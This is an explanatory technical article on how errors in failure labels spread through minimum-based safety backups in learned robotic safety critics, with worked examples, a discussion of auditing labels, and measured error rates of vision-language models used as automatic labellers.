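# How errors in failure labels spread through minimum-based safety backups

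## Safety values, failure labels and the minimum backup

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how close a system will come to failure if it acts as well as it can from now on. Engineers use safety critics mostly in robotics, to monitor another controller and replace its actions when they would lead to harm. Safety critics are based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to calculate the states from which a system can no longer avoid a forbidden outcome. Exact calculation is feasible only for small systems. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous state variables. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network, which needs examples of what counts as failure.

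People or programs supply those examples as labels, some of which will be wrong. The harm from a wrong label depends on the rule that carries information from later states back to earlier ones.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles on a table without spilling any. The states with candy on the table count as failures in themselves and form the failure set. If the arm grips the closed end of the bag and yanks it upwards, a spill becomes unavoidable before any candy leaves the bag, and slowing down or tilting the bag back cannot prevent it. Such a state belongs to the unsafe region, which contains all states from which the system cannot avoid failure. The failure set is the part of the unsafe region where the failure has already happened.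 Control theorists call the unsafe region the backward reachable tube. *CrossSafe* (2026) calls it the "backward reachable set", and Fisac's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), call it the "unsafe set".

The margin function ℓ(s) is negative for states in the failure set and non-negative outside it. For a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle of radius half a metre, Nakamura and colleagues use ℓ = x² + y² − 0.5², which is negative exactly when the car is inside the obstacle. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will meet from s onwards if it takes its best actions. A negative safety value means that failure is unavoidable. Just after the yank, the bag is in a state where ℓ is still positive but V is already negative. The purpose of computing V is to identify such states.

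A safety critic approximates V, usually with a neural network that takes a state and an action. A safety filter uses the critic at runtime to check each action that the main controller proposes. If the safety value of the state that would follow is above a threshold, the action goes ahead; otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. In theory the threshold is zero. Nakamura and colleagues note that practitioners often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays, and they use 0.3 on the real arm and 0.4 in a simulated task.

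### The minimum backup

The safety value obeys an equation that links each state to its successors:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The safety value of a state is the smaller of its margin and the best safety value one step ahead. When used as an update, this equation is called the minimum backup, because it carries values back from later states to earlier ones. Since the equation takes the maximum over actions, one good action is enough to save a state. It also takes the minimum over time, so driving with a comfortable margin after a collision does not make up for the collision.

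Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, adds up rewards instead of taking a minimum. Its backup is V(s) = max over actions of { r + γV(next state) }, where r is the reward for the step and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A sum allows many good steps to outweigh a bad one. Four steps worth +1 and one failure worth −1 add up to +3 (without discounting), while their minimum is −1. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call additive payoffs "unsuitable for reasoning about safety" for this reason.

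A designer can raise the penalty until a policy can't gain reward by failing, but then has to find the right penalty. In a simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. A policy trained on a reward for lifting and a penalty for toppling still knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 runs, although the researchers had tuned the reward weights. Adding a minimum-based safety filter reduced this to 10 runs. With SQRL, a safety critic that estimates the discounted chance of a violation, the robot knocked over a block in 14 runs at one threshold. At a stricter threshold, it did so in 11 runs and left the task unfinished in 35. The differences in toppling are small and come from one simulated task, and the gap between 10 and 11 means little, but the 35 unfinished runs are harder to attribute to chance.

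Sign conventions differ between papers. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) and *λ-Reachability* (2026) use positive values for violations, so their formulas have a maximum over time where the equivalent formula above has a minimum.

### A row of five states

Consider a system with five states in a row, s1 to s5, where each step moves it one state to the right. States s1 to s4 have margin +1. State s5 is a failure with margin −1, and the system stays there once it arrives. In the bag example, s2 could be the moment before the yank, s3 the yank itself and s5 the spill.

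We first assume that moving right is the only action. We start with V equal to ℓ everywhere and apply the minimum backup repeatedly. On the first pass, s4 becomes min{+1, −1} = −1, but s3 stays at +1 because its backup uses the old value of s4, which was +1. The second pass changes s3 to −1, the third changes s2, and the fourth changes s1.

If the system can also stop in s2 and stay there, the backup in s2 becomes min{+1, max(+1, −1)} = +1, where the +1 inside the maximum comes from stopping and the −1 from moving on. State s1 leads to s2, so s1 is safe as well.

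| State | Margin ℓ | V, no alternative | V, with "stop" in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| s2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| s3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| s4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| s5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The upstream reach of a failure is the number of steps before it at which the safety value is still negative. It is four in the first case and two in the second. Distance does not weaken the −1. It reaches s1 unchanged in the first case, and it would reach the far end of a row of a thousand states unchanged too. Only a safe alternative action stops it from spreading further back. In a critic over states and actions, s2 has two entries, −1 for moving right and +1 for stopping, so a safety filter would block moving right and allow stopping.

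The equation can have more than one solution, as the row shows. With the stop action, the equation for s2 is V(s2) = min{+1, max(V(s2), −1)}, which every number from −1 to +1 satisfies. The calculation above found the right value because it started from V = ℓ. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, and if its initial value for s2 were −1, the backup would never correct it. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that, more generally, any sufficiently negative constant assigned to all states solves the undiscounted equation.

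Fisac and colleagues, building on that work, brought a discounted version into reinforcement learning, and later papers credit them with the form now in common use:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

With γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated backups approach it from any starting point, so learning can converge. For stopping at s2, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is +1. Discounting also shifts the values, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some discounted forms for changing what the value originally meant.

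### From labelled images to a critic

The margins in the row were given, but nobody can write down a margin function for a bag of candy, because the cameras do not show where the candy is inside the bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learn the margin from yes/no labels, in a method they call latent safety filters.

They began with 1,300 recordings of the arm: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which it picked up the bag cleanly and 150 in which the bag spilled. The lead author labelled them by hand, choosing one frame in each recording that separated the safe images from the failures that followed. This took about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds a recording.

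The researchers then trained a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. A pretrained vision network first condenses each image into a latent state, a long list of numbers that describes what is in view. The world model predicts the next latent state, rather than the next image, from the last three latent states and the actions taken.

Next comes the margin function, a small classifier that takes a latent state z and returns a number ℓ(z). Its training penalty depends on the label:

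- safe image: max{ 0, δ − ℓ(z) }
- failure image: max{ 0, δ + ℓ(z) }

This hinge-type loss averages the penalties within each group and adds the two averages. The small positive number δ rules out the useless solution of scoring every image zero. If δ = 0.5, for example, a safe image with a score of −0.2 has a penalty of 0.7, one with +0.2 has a penalty of 0.3, and one with +0.5 or more has none. The labels therefore determine the sign of the score but barely constrain its size. Two images equally far from a spill may score +0.6 and +6, which is why Nakamura and colleagues compress the scores into a fixed range before running the backup.

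The last step is reinforcement learning inside the world model. The algorithm starts from the latent state of a recorded image, tries actions, uses the world model to predict the results, and applies the discounted minimum backup with the learned ℓ. The arm does not move during this stage, so this training causes no spills. Labels affect the critic only through the classifier, whose output enters every backup.

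In the block-lifting simulation, the result appeared to match the theory. During one bad sequence, the classifier reported failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over, but the safety value had turned negative fourteen steps earlier, when they began to tip. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues filtered a policy they had deliberately trained on bad grasps. Spills fell from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and three of those four runs lost only one Skittle each.

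None of this isolates the effect of the labels. For the simulated car, the researchers could compute the true unsafe region on a grid, and the sign of the learned safety value agreed with it on 97.6% of states, but the labels came from the simulator and were correct. For the Skittles, a person made the labels, and nobody can compute the true unsafe region. Nakamura and colleagues leave to future work the question of how errors in one learned part affect the rest. No published experiment seems to have deliberately put wrong failure labels into a minimum-based critic and measured the effect. For now, most of what we can say about how such errors spread is derived from the backup.

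### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

A spurious failure label marks a safe state as a failure, and a missed failure label marks a failure state as safe. When a single frame separates the safe part of a recording from the failure, misplacing that frame can produce either error. The arm's cameras recorded 15 images a second, so placing the frame one second too early creates about 15 spurious failure labels in a row, and placing it one second too late creates about 15 missed ones.

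It matters whether an error repeats. If a tired labeller occasionally presses the wrong key, the errors are independent across samples. If the labeller always overlooks candy that rolls behind the bag, the error is fixed. It recurs whenever the same kind of state comes up, and collecting more labels from the same person will not reduce it. Some states are also ambiguous, meaning that competent labellers disagree about them or the observation does not settle the label. A Skittle resting on the lip of the bag might be one.

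The safety value has its own errors. A state is falsely unsafe if the critic gives it a negative value although the system could avoid failure, and falsely safe in the opposite case. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, stress that a learned value function's approximation error has no preferred sign, so we should expect both kinds.

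A critic can misjudge which states are safe even when every failure label in its training data is correct. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model on data without right turns, the critic rated states as unsafe if only a right turn would have saved them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the opposite error. Its world model had no data on a car entering one of two forbidden zones, and when a predicted path led into that zone, the model placed the car back in a safe spot. A critic trained on such predictions will rate a route into the zone as safe.

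"False positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers. To someone who builds a failure detector, a "positive" is an alarm, so a false positive is a safe state labelled as a failure. A reachability paper may instead take "safe" as the positive class, which makes a false positive a dangerous state labelled as safe. Nakamura and colleagues do this without saying so. For the car, they report 75.9% of states as correctly safe, 0.3% as falsely safe, 2.1% as falsely unsafe and 21.7% as correctly unsafe, with an F1 score (a common summary of a classifier's accuracy on its positive class) of 0.984. That score matches these percentages only if "safe" is the positive class; with "unsafe" as the positive class, it would be about 0.948. Seo and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, use "false-positive" in the detector's sense, for a familiar situation that sets off the alarm. Some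 newer work avoids the ambiguity. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), for example, reports "false safe" and "false unsafe" rates.

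## What one wrong label does to the safe set

We can calculate exactly how far one wrong label spreads if each action has one known result, we leave out discounting, and the label changes the margin only at the states it covers. With a learned classifier, the wrong label would also change the margins of similar-looking states.

V still means the smallest margin along the best path. We have to specify this because the undiscounted equation can have several solutions. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) covers the related reach-avoid problem, where the system must also arrive at a target, and points out that some solutions misplace the boundary between success and failure. *λ-Reachability* notes that the undiscounted update is also not a contraction, meaning it need not bring two different starting guesses closer together.

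### Lower margins never raise the value

Lowering ℓ at some states and leaving it unchanged elsewhere cannot raise V at any state. The labels don't affect the dynamics, so any sequence of actions from a state s still leads through the same states. Every margin along the way is the same or lower, and so is the smallest one. Since this holds for every sequence, the largest minimum that any sequence can achieve, which is V(s), is also the same or lower. By the same argument, raising ℓ cannot lower V.

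A spurious failure label lowers ℓ and can only make states falsely unsafe, while a missed failure label raises ℓ and can only make states falsely safe. If a critic trained on labels whose only errors are spurious failures rates a dangerous action as safe, the cause is something other than the labels, such as the world model.

Someone who knows which labels are doubtful can compute V twice, once with all the doubtful states marked as failures and once with all of them marked as safe. If the remaining labels are correct, the true V lies between the two results at every state. Wherever both results have the same sign, the doubtful labels don't affect whether the state is classified as safe.

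Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, derive similar bounds for a different error, the one that comes from using a grid. They divide the state space into cells, compute lower and upper bounds on V for each cell, and split the cells whose bounds are too loose to classify them. They tested the method on systems with up to five dimensions. Their guarantees take the user's failure set as given, so a wrong label carries over into the certified result.

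### Two patches can block both ways round

Let F be the failure set and U(F) its unsafe region, the states from which every sequence of actions eventually enters F. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks a patch S outside F as failure. The backup then uses F ∪ S as the failure set, and the unsafe region becomes U(F ∪ S), the states from which every sequence eventually enters F or S. If the margin is −1 for states labelled as failure and +1 for all others, this follows from the definition, since V(s) is −1 exactly when every sequence from s reaches a state with margin −1.

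Some spurious labels leave the unsafe region unchanged. If S lies inside U(F), every path that enters S goes on to enter F anyway, so U(F ∪ S) = U(F). In the Skittles task, a labeller might mark the failure a few frames early, after the yank but before any candy has left the bag. The spill is already unavoidable in those frames, so the mistake is harmless. In the block-lifting sequence, the safety value turned negative fourteen steps before the classifier reported failure. If that value was right, a labeller could have marked the failure up to fourteen steps early on that sequence without changing the unsafe region. Marking a frame from before the yank in the Skittles task would enlarge the unsafe region, because the arm could still have put the bag down.

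The damage from a patch outside U(F) depends on which other states are labeled failures. U(F ∪ S) contains every state in U(F) or U(S), and it can contain more. Suppose a road forks at state a into a left lane b and a right lane c, which rejoin at d. The car can't stop before d, and once it reaches d it is permanently safe.

| States labelled as failures | Unsafe region at and after the fork |
|---|---|
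| b | b |
| c | c |
| b and c | a, b, c |

With only b labelled, the car takes the right lane, and with only c labelled, it takes the left. With both labelled, a becomes unsafe, although it is in neither of the unsafe regions that the labels produce separately. Every state on the road leading up to a also becomes unsafe, however long that road is. If b is a real obstacle and c is a spurious label, that one wrong label makes the whole road up to a unsafe. If both labels are spurious, either one alone would have made only one state unsafe.

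Control theorists face this problem when they split a large system into smaller ones to save computing time. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) computes an unsafe region for each subsystem and examines when these regions combine to give the unsafe region for the whole system. For an unsafe set made of two parts, they do if each subsystem has its own controls. If the subsystems share controls, the combined region can be too small, because the action that avoids one part may differ from the action that avoids the other. At the fork, steering right avoids b and steering left avoids c, but the car can't do both at once.

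The same difficulty arises in robot planning with inevitable collision states, which are states from which a collision will follow whatever the robot does. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the concept. In *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) note that one cannot compute these states separately for each obstacle, so a new object normally requires recalculating them. They propose a modified method that adds obstacles one at a time.

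To measure the harm from a suspect label, we have to compare the unsafe region with and without it, leaving all the other labels in place. Running the backup with that label alone doesn't measure this harm. If some of the other labels are wrong too, the result can change when someone corrects them.

### A car that can only brake

A car drives forwards along a straight road, brakes at up to 5 m/s² and cannot steer. Its state is its position and speed. The road is clear, but a labeller has marked the metre between 50 m and 51 m as a failure. The time steps are short enough that the car can't cross the whole patch in one step.

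The car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. At 20 m/s that is 40 m, so every position from 10 m up to the patch is falsely unsafe. At 10 m/s it is 10 m, so the falsely unsafe stretch starts at 40 m. Halving the speed cuts the length of this stretch to a quarter. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, derives the same quadratic growth for a particle with a maximum acceleration of 1, which needs v²/2 to stop. He also points out that an object moving away from an obstacle is safe at any speed, so the car is safe again once it passes 51 m.

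On a chart of position against speed, the patch covers an area of 1 × 20 = 20 for speeds up to 20 m/s. The backup adds a falsely unsafe area in front of it, equal to the integral of v²/10 from 0 to 20. This is about 267, more than thirteen times the area that the labeller marked.

The practical loss is even larger, because a safety filter would stop the car in front of the patch. The car would never reach the road beyond 51 m, even though the critic would correctly rate all of it as safe.

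In self-driving cars, such patches appear as ghost vehicles, which the perception software reports although nothing is there. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, calculate where a ghost could matter. They require that no ghost make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second. For a car travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary ghost straight ahead, this gives 10 m of reaction distance plus 57 m of braking distance. Their full calculation also allows both vehicles to steer and the ghost to move.

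Topan and colleagues' zone contains every ghost that the car could hit under this gentle braking, even if another manoeuvre would avoid it. This makes the zone larger than an unsafe region, but it lets them check ghosts one at a time. If the same braking avoids each ghost however the vehicles steer, it avoids all of them together, so the problem at the fork cannot arise. On recorded traffic, they compared their zone with a simple circle around the car. The circle included a harmless ghost in one scene and left out a ghost that mattered in another.

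### Steering, stopping and bottlenecks

Now suppose the car can steer, accelerating sideways at up to 5 m/s² while keeping its forward speed. The patch is 2 m wide, and the car, which we treat as a point, is heading for its middle. To clear the patch, the car has to move 1 m sideways, which takes √(2 × 1/5) ≈ 0.63 seconds. In that time it travels about 13 m forward at 20 m/s, or about 6 m at 10 m/s.

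| Speed | Falsely unsafe distance, braking only | Braking or steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | about 6 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | about 13 m |

The loss shrinks to the states from which the car can neither stop before the patch nor steer around it. It also tapers towards the edges of the patch, where the car has less far to move sideways. At 20 m/s, a car that only has to move 25 cm sideways can wait until 6 m before the patch to swerve.

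These figures assume enough free road beside the patch. When the car clears the edge, it is moving sideways at about 3 m/s and needs roughly another metre to straighten out. If a kerb is in the way, the car has to start steering earlier. If the patch covers the full width of the road, for instance where it narrows to cross a bridge, the car can't steer around it, and the same labelling error again causes a loss of 40 m at 20 m/s.

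The loss ends at 40 m because the car can stop. LaValle describes a small aeroplane, which cannot stop, flying into a cave with a network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a crash, so the unsafe region contains the whole cave and the states outside from which the plane cannot avoid entering. If the cave instead had one exit that the plane could fly through, and someone wrongly labelled that exit a failure, the backup would rule out the same states.

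How much damage a wrong label does upstream therefore depends on control authority, meaning how much the available actions can change what happens next. Systems without momentum are at one extreme, because they can halt wherever they are. LaValle notes that their region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacles themselves, so a patch of states wrongly labeled as failures removes only those states from the safe set. A slow robot arm moving through empty space comes close to this.

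At the other extreme, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) studies robot motions in which each state determines the next, so there are no actions to choose between. The safety value is the smallest margin along the one path the robot will follow, and a spurious patch makes every state whose path crosses it falsely unsafe. Several patches together affect only the states that each would affect alone, because there are no alternative routes for them to block. Vats and colleagues prove that their safe set is the largest possible for the given motion, but their proof, like the guarantees of Tabbara and colleagues, takes the failure set as given.

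A learned critic's safe set depends on the control authority in its world model. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, the critic did not account for escapes to the right. In such a model, a patch wrongly labeled as failure on the left side of the road would do as much damage to the safe set as one across the full width.

### When other labels close a missed failure

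A backup can make up for a missed failure label, even though it only passes on the margins it receives. Let M be the part of the failure set F that the labeller missed, and suppose the rest of F is labelled correctly. A state in M gets a negative safety value if every continuation from it reaches one of the labelled failures. If this holds for all of M, the unsafe region is exactly what it would have been with perfect labels, because any path that enters M must later reach a labelled failure.

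Suppose that in the braking car example, everything beyond 100 m is a wall, but the first metre of the wall is wrongly labelled safe. We assume for now that the model lets the car brake inside the wall as if it were on open road. A car that enters this metre at speed v stops after v²/10 metres. If v is above √10 ≈ 3.2 m/s, the car runs past the first metre into the part of the wall labelled unsafe, so the critic still rates it as unsafe. The critic rates slower cars as safe because they stop within the metre.

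The wrong label moves the whole boundary of the unsafe region by a metre. At 20 m/s the car must start braking by 60 m, but the critic's boundary is at 61 m. If the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 39) ≈ 3.2 m/s.

If the failure consists only of that metre, as with a pothole in an otherwise good road, there are no failure labels beyond it. The critic then rates the pothole as safe at every speed and the 40 m before it as safe at 20 m/s, so a safety filter does not intervene.

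A real wall can have the same effect as the pothole, because it stops the car. If the model predicts that the car stops within the first metre, the car never reaches the labelled part, and every state in its predicted future is labelled safe. So whether a missed failure is closed depends on both the layout of the failure set and what the model predicts after the failure.

Missed labels are easier to correct when a failure lasts than when it is brief. Once an arm spills Skittles on the table, it is unlikely to put them back in the bag. If the labeller marks the spill one second late, the 15 mislabelled frames all lead to correctly labelled ones, and in theory the backup corrects them. But suppose a gripper squeezes a ripe tomato too hard for half a second and then lets go, and the later images show no bruise. If the labeller misses that half-second, the backup has no later failure label with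 which to correct the error.

Sampling can produce the same gap without any mistake by the labeller. At 15 frames a second, a car at 20 m/s moves 1.3 m between frames, so a pothole one metre long may fall between two of them. The backup takes the minimum only over the states it visits. If a slight change of speed would place the pothole between two steps, the maximum over actions will select that change.

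Episodes that end at the failure frame are also vulnerable. Many simulators stop as soon as a collision occurs, and people often stop recording then too. If the backup uses the last frame's margin as its value, that frame holds all the information about the failure. If the frame is mislabeled, its value becomes +1, and no later frame can correct it. Recording for a few more seconds gives the backup more failure states, provided that the failure lasts and the extra frames are labeled correctly.

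### The best action leads into the hole

Suppose a parked lorry blocks the left lane and an open trench crosses the right lane. A car approaching at 20 m/s has to start braking 40 m before them. If the labeller missed the trench, the critic rates the right lane as clear. The filter then lets the car keep its speed, and when the car gets close to the lorry, the filter may replace the driver's action with a turn into the trench.

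The cause is the maximum over actions. The critic needs only one apparently safe continuation to approve a state, and a missed failure can supply it even if the labels on every other continuation are correct. A spurious patch has the opposite effect, because the maximum avoids it for as long as another way is open. If the road were empty and someone had wrongly marked the left lane, the car would move over and lose very little. For the same reason, ten bad continuations with one missed label can make a state falsely safe, whereas one spurious label among ten good continuations changes nothing. (Random errors that recur along a path pull in the other direction, since the minimum picks out the lowest margin on the way.)

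The two kinds of error also differ in how they are discovered. A system that follows the critic avoids spurious patches, so it collects no evidence that they are safe. It does enter the holes, where an accident reveals the error.

### A bound on the value error

The safety value can never be further off than the worst margin. Let ε be the largest error in ℓ at any state. The wrong margin ℓ′ then lies between ℓ − ε and ℓ + ε everywhere. If we subtract ε from every margin, the smallest margin on every path falls by ε, and V falls by exactly ε. Since lower margins never raise V, the wrong value V′ must be at least V − ε. By the same reasoning it is at most V + ε, so for every state

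|V′(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε

This is useful when margins are graded. Suppose the car's margin is its distance to the wall in metres, and someone has measured the wall as starting at 101 m instead of 100 m. Every margin is then 1 m too high, and so is every safety value. A filter with a threshold of 1 m instead of zero would cancel the error.

When the margins are only +1 and −1, a wrong label has an error of 2. V and V′ both lie between −1 and +1, so they can never differ by more than 2 anyway, and the bound adds no information. The bound is also the same for one wrong label as for ten thousand. Tabbara and colleagues' method requires a margin function that changes at a limited rate within the region of interest, and a jump from +1 to −1 at the edge of a patch violates that condition.

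A small ε does not limit the number of states where the safety value V changes sign. Suppose a glider has to fly through a gap with half a metre to spare. If the margin in the gap is labelled 0.6 m too low, V drops from +0.5 to −0.1 there, and it also drops below zero at every earlier state from which the glider can no longer turn away. The error in V is at most 0.6 m at each of these states, but how much of the safe set is lost depends on how many of them there are.

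### When success labels override failure labels

A minimum can also spread success instead of failure. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge from recordings how close a robot is to completing a task. A value of −1 means that the task is complete and +1 that the robot will never complete it, so the minimum over time picks out the moment closest to success.

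Wang and colleagues' recordings stop after a fixed number of steps, and an episode that runs out of time counts as a failure even if the robot would have finished a moment later. To correct these pessimistic labels, they first compute values on the successful episodes alone, where a state k steps before completion gets the value 1 − 2γᵏ. They then run the backup on all episodes, using these values in place of the +1 labels where available. If a timed-out episode passes through a state that also occurs in a successful one, the minimum selects the lower value, and the backup carries it to the earlier states of the timed-out episode. Later states keep their pessimistic value unless they also occur in a successful episode.

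The tests of the method used a simulated pick-and-place task, a simulated arm putting a square nut on a peg, and a real arm that a person steered to fold a towel. Half of the episodes in each dataset were successes. The success metric is the share of frames, in a stretch of N frames ending in success, for which the estimated number of remaining steps is below N. The failure metric is the share of frames in timed-out episodes for which the estimate exceeds the usual length of the task.

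The method had the best success metric on all three tasks. On the towel task, where people had sometimes labeled similar-looking final states differently, its success metric was more than twice that of the next-best method. The method also consistently had the worst failure metric, although Wang and colleagues describe the gap as small. When they removed the step that carries values over from successful episodes, the success metric fell and the failure metric rose slightly on every task, which links the trade-off to that step.

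The poor score on the failure metric may be partly an artefact, because the metric counts every timed-out episode as a failure. If a robot was about to succeed when the recording stopped, a method is penalized for correctly predicting success. But Wang and colleagues accept that some of the corrections are wrong. Their network can't identify exactly when two episodes share a state, so it also carries success over to hopeless states that look like promising ones. They think this problem is worst when the images contain few visual cues. In the nut task, successful and timed-out episodes often looked identical until something went wrong.

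Wang and colleagues did not deliberately insert wrong labels, and their method evaluates a fixed policy instead of choosing the best action. Labels should still spread the same way in a safety critic, but with the roles reversed. The critic gives failure the lower number, so a spurious failure label can override the safe labels on the states before it. If the critic's network also fails to distinguish similar images, the label may affect recordings that never passed through the mislabelled state.

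## Checking the labels and deciding ambiguous cases

The backup uses every margin without checking it, so training does not reveal which labels are wrong. Looking for errors before training is less work, because a correction then takes seconds and does not require a new critic. An audit should estimate how many failures are labeled safe and how many safe states are labeled as failures, and find out why. It will also turn up ambiguous states, and someone has to decide how to treat them.

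### Relabelling a sample

In an audit, a second person labels a random sample of the data without seeing the original labels, since people tend to go along with an answer they have seen. Where the two labels disagree, someone determines the correct one from better evidence, such as another camera angle, a force sensor or a simulator's log. Without that step, the audit measures only disagreement, since the second labeller may be the one who is wrong.

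The audit should report both the spurious rate, which is the share of safe states labelled as failures, and the missed rate, which is the share of failures labelled as safe. A single error rate would not show whether the labels make the unsafe region too large or too small.

Suppose the second labeller finds no errors. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n independent checks all find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 checks with no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

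Finding no missed failures in an audit is weak evidence of accurate labelling when failures are rare. Suppose a labeller marked 200 of 10,000 frames as failures, all correctly, and an auditor checks 300 of the other 9,800 and finds no failures. Up to 1% of those 9,800 frames, or 98, could still be missed failures, in which case the labeller would have missed a third of the 298 total. To show that the labeller missed at most 5% of all failures, the auditor would need to check about 2,800 frames and find none.

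The checks also have to be independent, but errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. In the Skittles recordings of Nakamura and colleagues, one misplaced frame could produce 15 wrong labels in a row. Three hundred frames from ten recordings may therefore provide little more information than ten independent checks. It's better to draw the recordings at random and take one frame from each.

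Errors tend to cluster around the moment when the label changes, so it makes sense to check a larger share of the frames there and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 frames lie within a second of a label change. The auditor checks 300 of these and 300 of the other 9,000, and finds 30 errors near the changes and none elsewhere. The best estimate is 100 wrong labels, which is 10% of the 1,000 frames near the changes, though the other frames could contain up to about 90 more. Dividing 30 errors by 600 checks without the correction would give an error rate of 5%, or 500 wrong labels, which is far too many.

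Labels in narrow passages and in the last frames of episodes that stop at a failure are also worth extra checks, because errors there do more damage.

### Errors that come back

The auditor can separate independent errors from fixed ones by giving labellers some of their own frames again a few days later. If a labeller changes their answer, the error was probably an independent slip. If they repeat the answer and their colleagues disagree, the error is fixed in that person. If everyone agrees but the force sensor data contradict their label, the fault lies in the images or the labelling rule.

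More labels help when labelers make independent errors. If three people each mislabel 10% of frames independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three overlook candy behind the bag, the vote will miss it too. A classifier can average out independent errors over many similar frames, and statistical methods can correct for them when their rates are known. If labelers consistently make the same error, the classifier will learn it as part of the definition of failure.

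### How often automatic labellers are wrong

Labelling by hand is slow, but a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, could do it instead. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven such models in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They recorded 5,000 runs of a simulated robot arm moving groceries around a table with a book, a milk carton and a wine bottle in the way. Each model received images of one moment from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist, and had to answer whether the robot had violated an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle". The simulator's logs provided the correct answers for 250 failures and 250 non-failures.

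| Model | Failures recognised | Non-failures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Gemini had the best overall accuracy but still missed more than 40% of the failures. Most of the models were biased towards "safe", and two never labelled any frame a failure. RoboBrain2.0-32B had the opposite bias and labelled nearly two thirds of the safe frames as failures, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 60.6%.

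Part of the problem is that the models often misjudge what is in the picture. Gemini correctly identified the object the gripper was holding 74.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 46.0% of the time. Showing ten consecutive frames instead of one did not help, and Gemini then recognised only 37.6% of the sequences that contained a failure. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it should almost always recognise a failure visible in all ten frames. The low figure suggests that many errors repeat across frames, although some sequences may have contained only one frame with a failure, and the question was worded differently. Even a correct answer about a sequence would not identify which frame a margin function should mark.

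The test may be slightly unfair to the models. The prompt told them to count an avoided object as a failure if it had visibly moved, even after the robot had let go, but the stated rule for the true labels mentions only contact and toppling. A model that correctly noticed a carton pushed aside but still upright could be marked wrong. A single image rarely shows that an object has moved, so this mismatch probably explains few of the errors. Tabbara and colleagues judged the models too unreliable to define failure and trained their safety critics on distances from the simulator.

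### When failures are rare

Half of the frames in that test were failures. Gemini labelled 153 frames as failures, and 12 of those labels (8%) were wrong. Robot recordings usually contain far fewer failures, so a much larger share of the failure labels would be wrong at the same false-positive rate.

Take 10,000 frames of which 2%, or 200, are failures, and assume that the error rates stay the same.

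| Labeller | Failures caught | Failures missed | Spurious labels | Share of failure labels that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 113 | 87 | 470 | 81% | 94.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 171 | 29 | 6,311 | 97% | 36.6% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 200 | 0 | none given | 98.0% |

About four in five of Gemini's failure labels are now wrong. Gemini is no worse at judging frames than before, but there are now 49 safe frames for every failure, and it labels 4.8% of the safe frames as failures. Overall accuracy is no longer a useful measure, because a labeller that calls every frame safe scores higher than Gemini.

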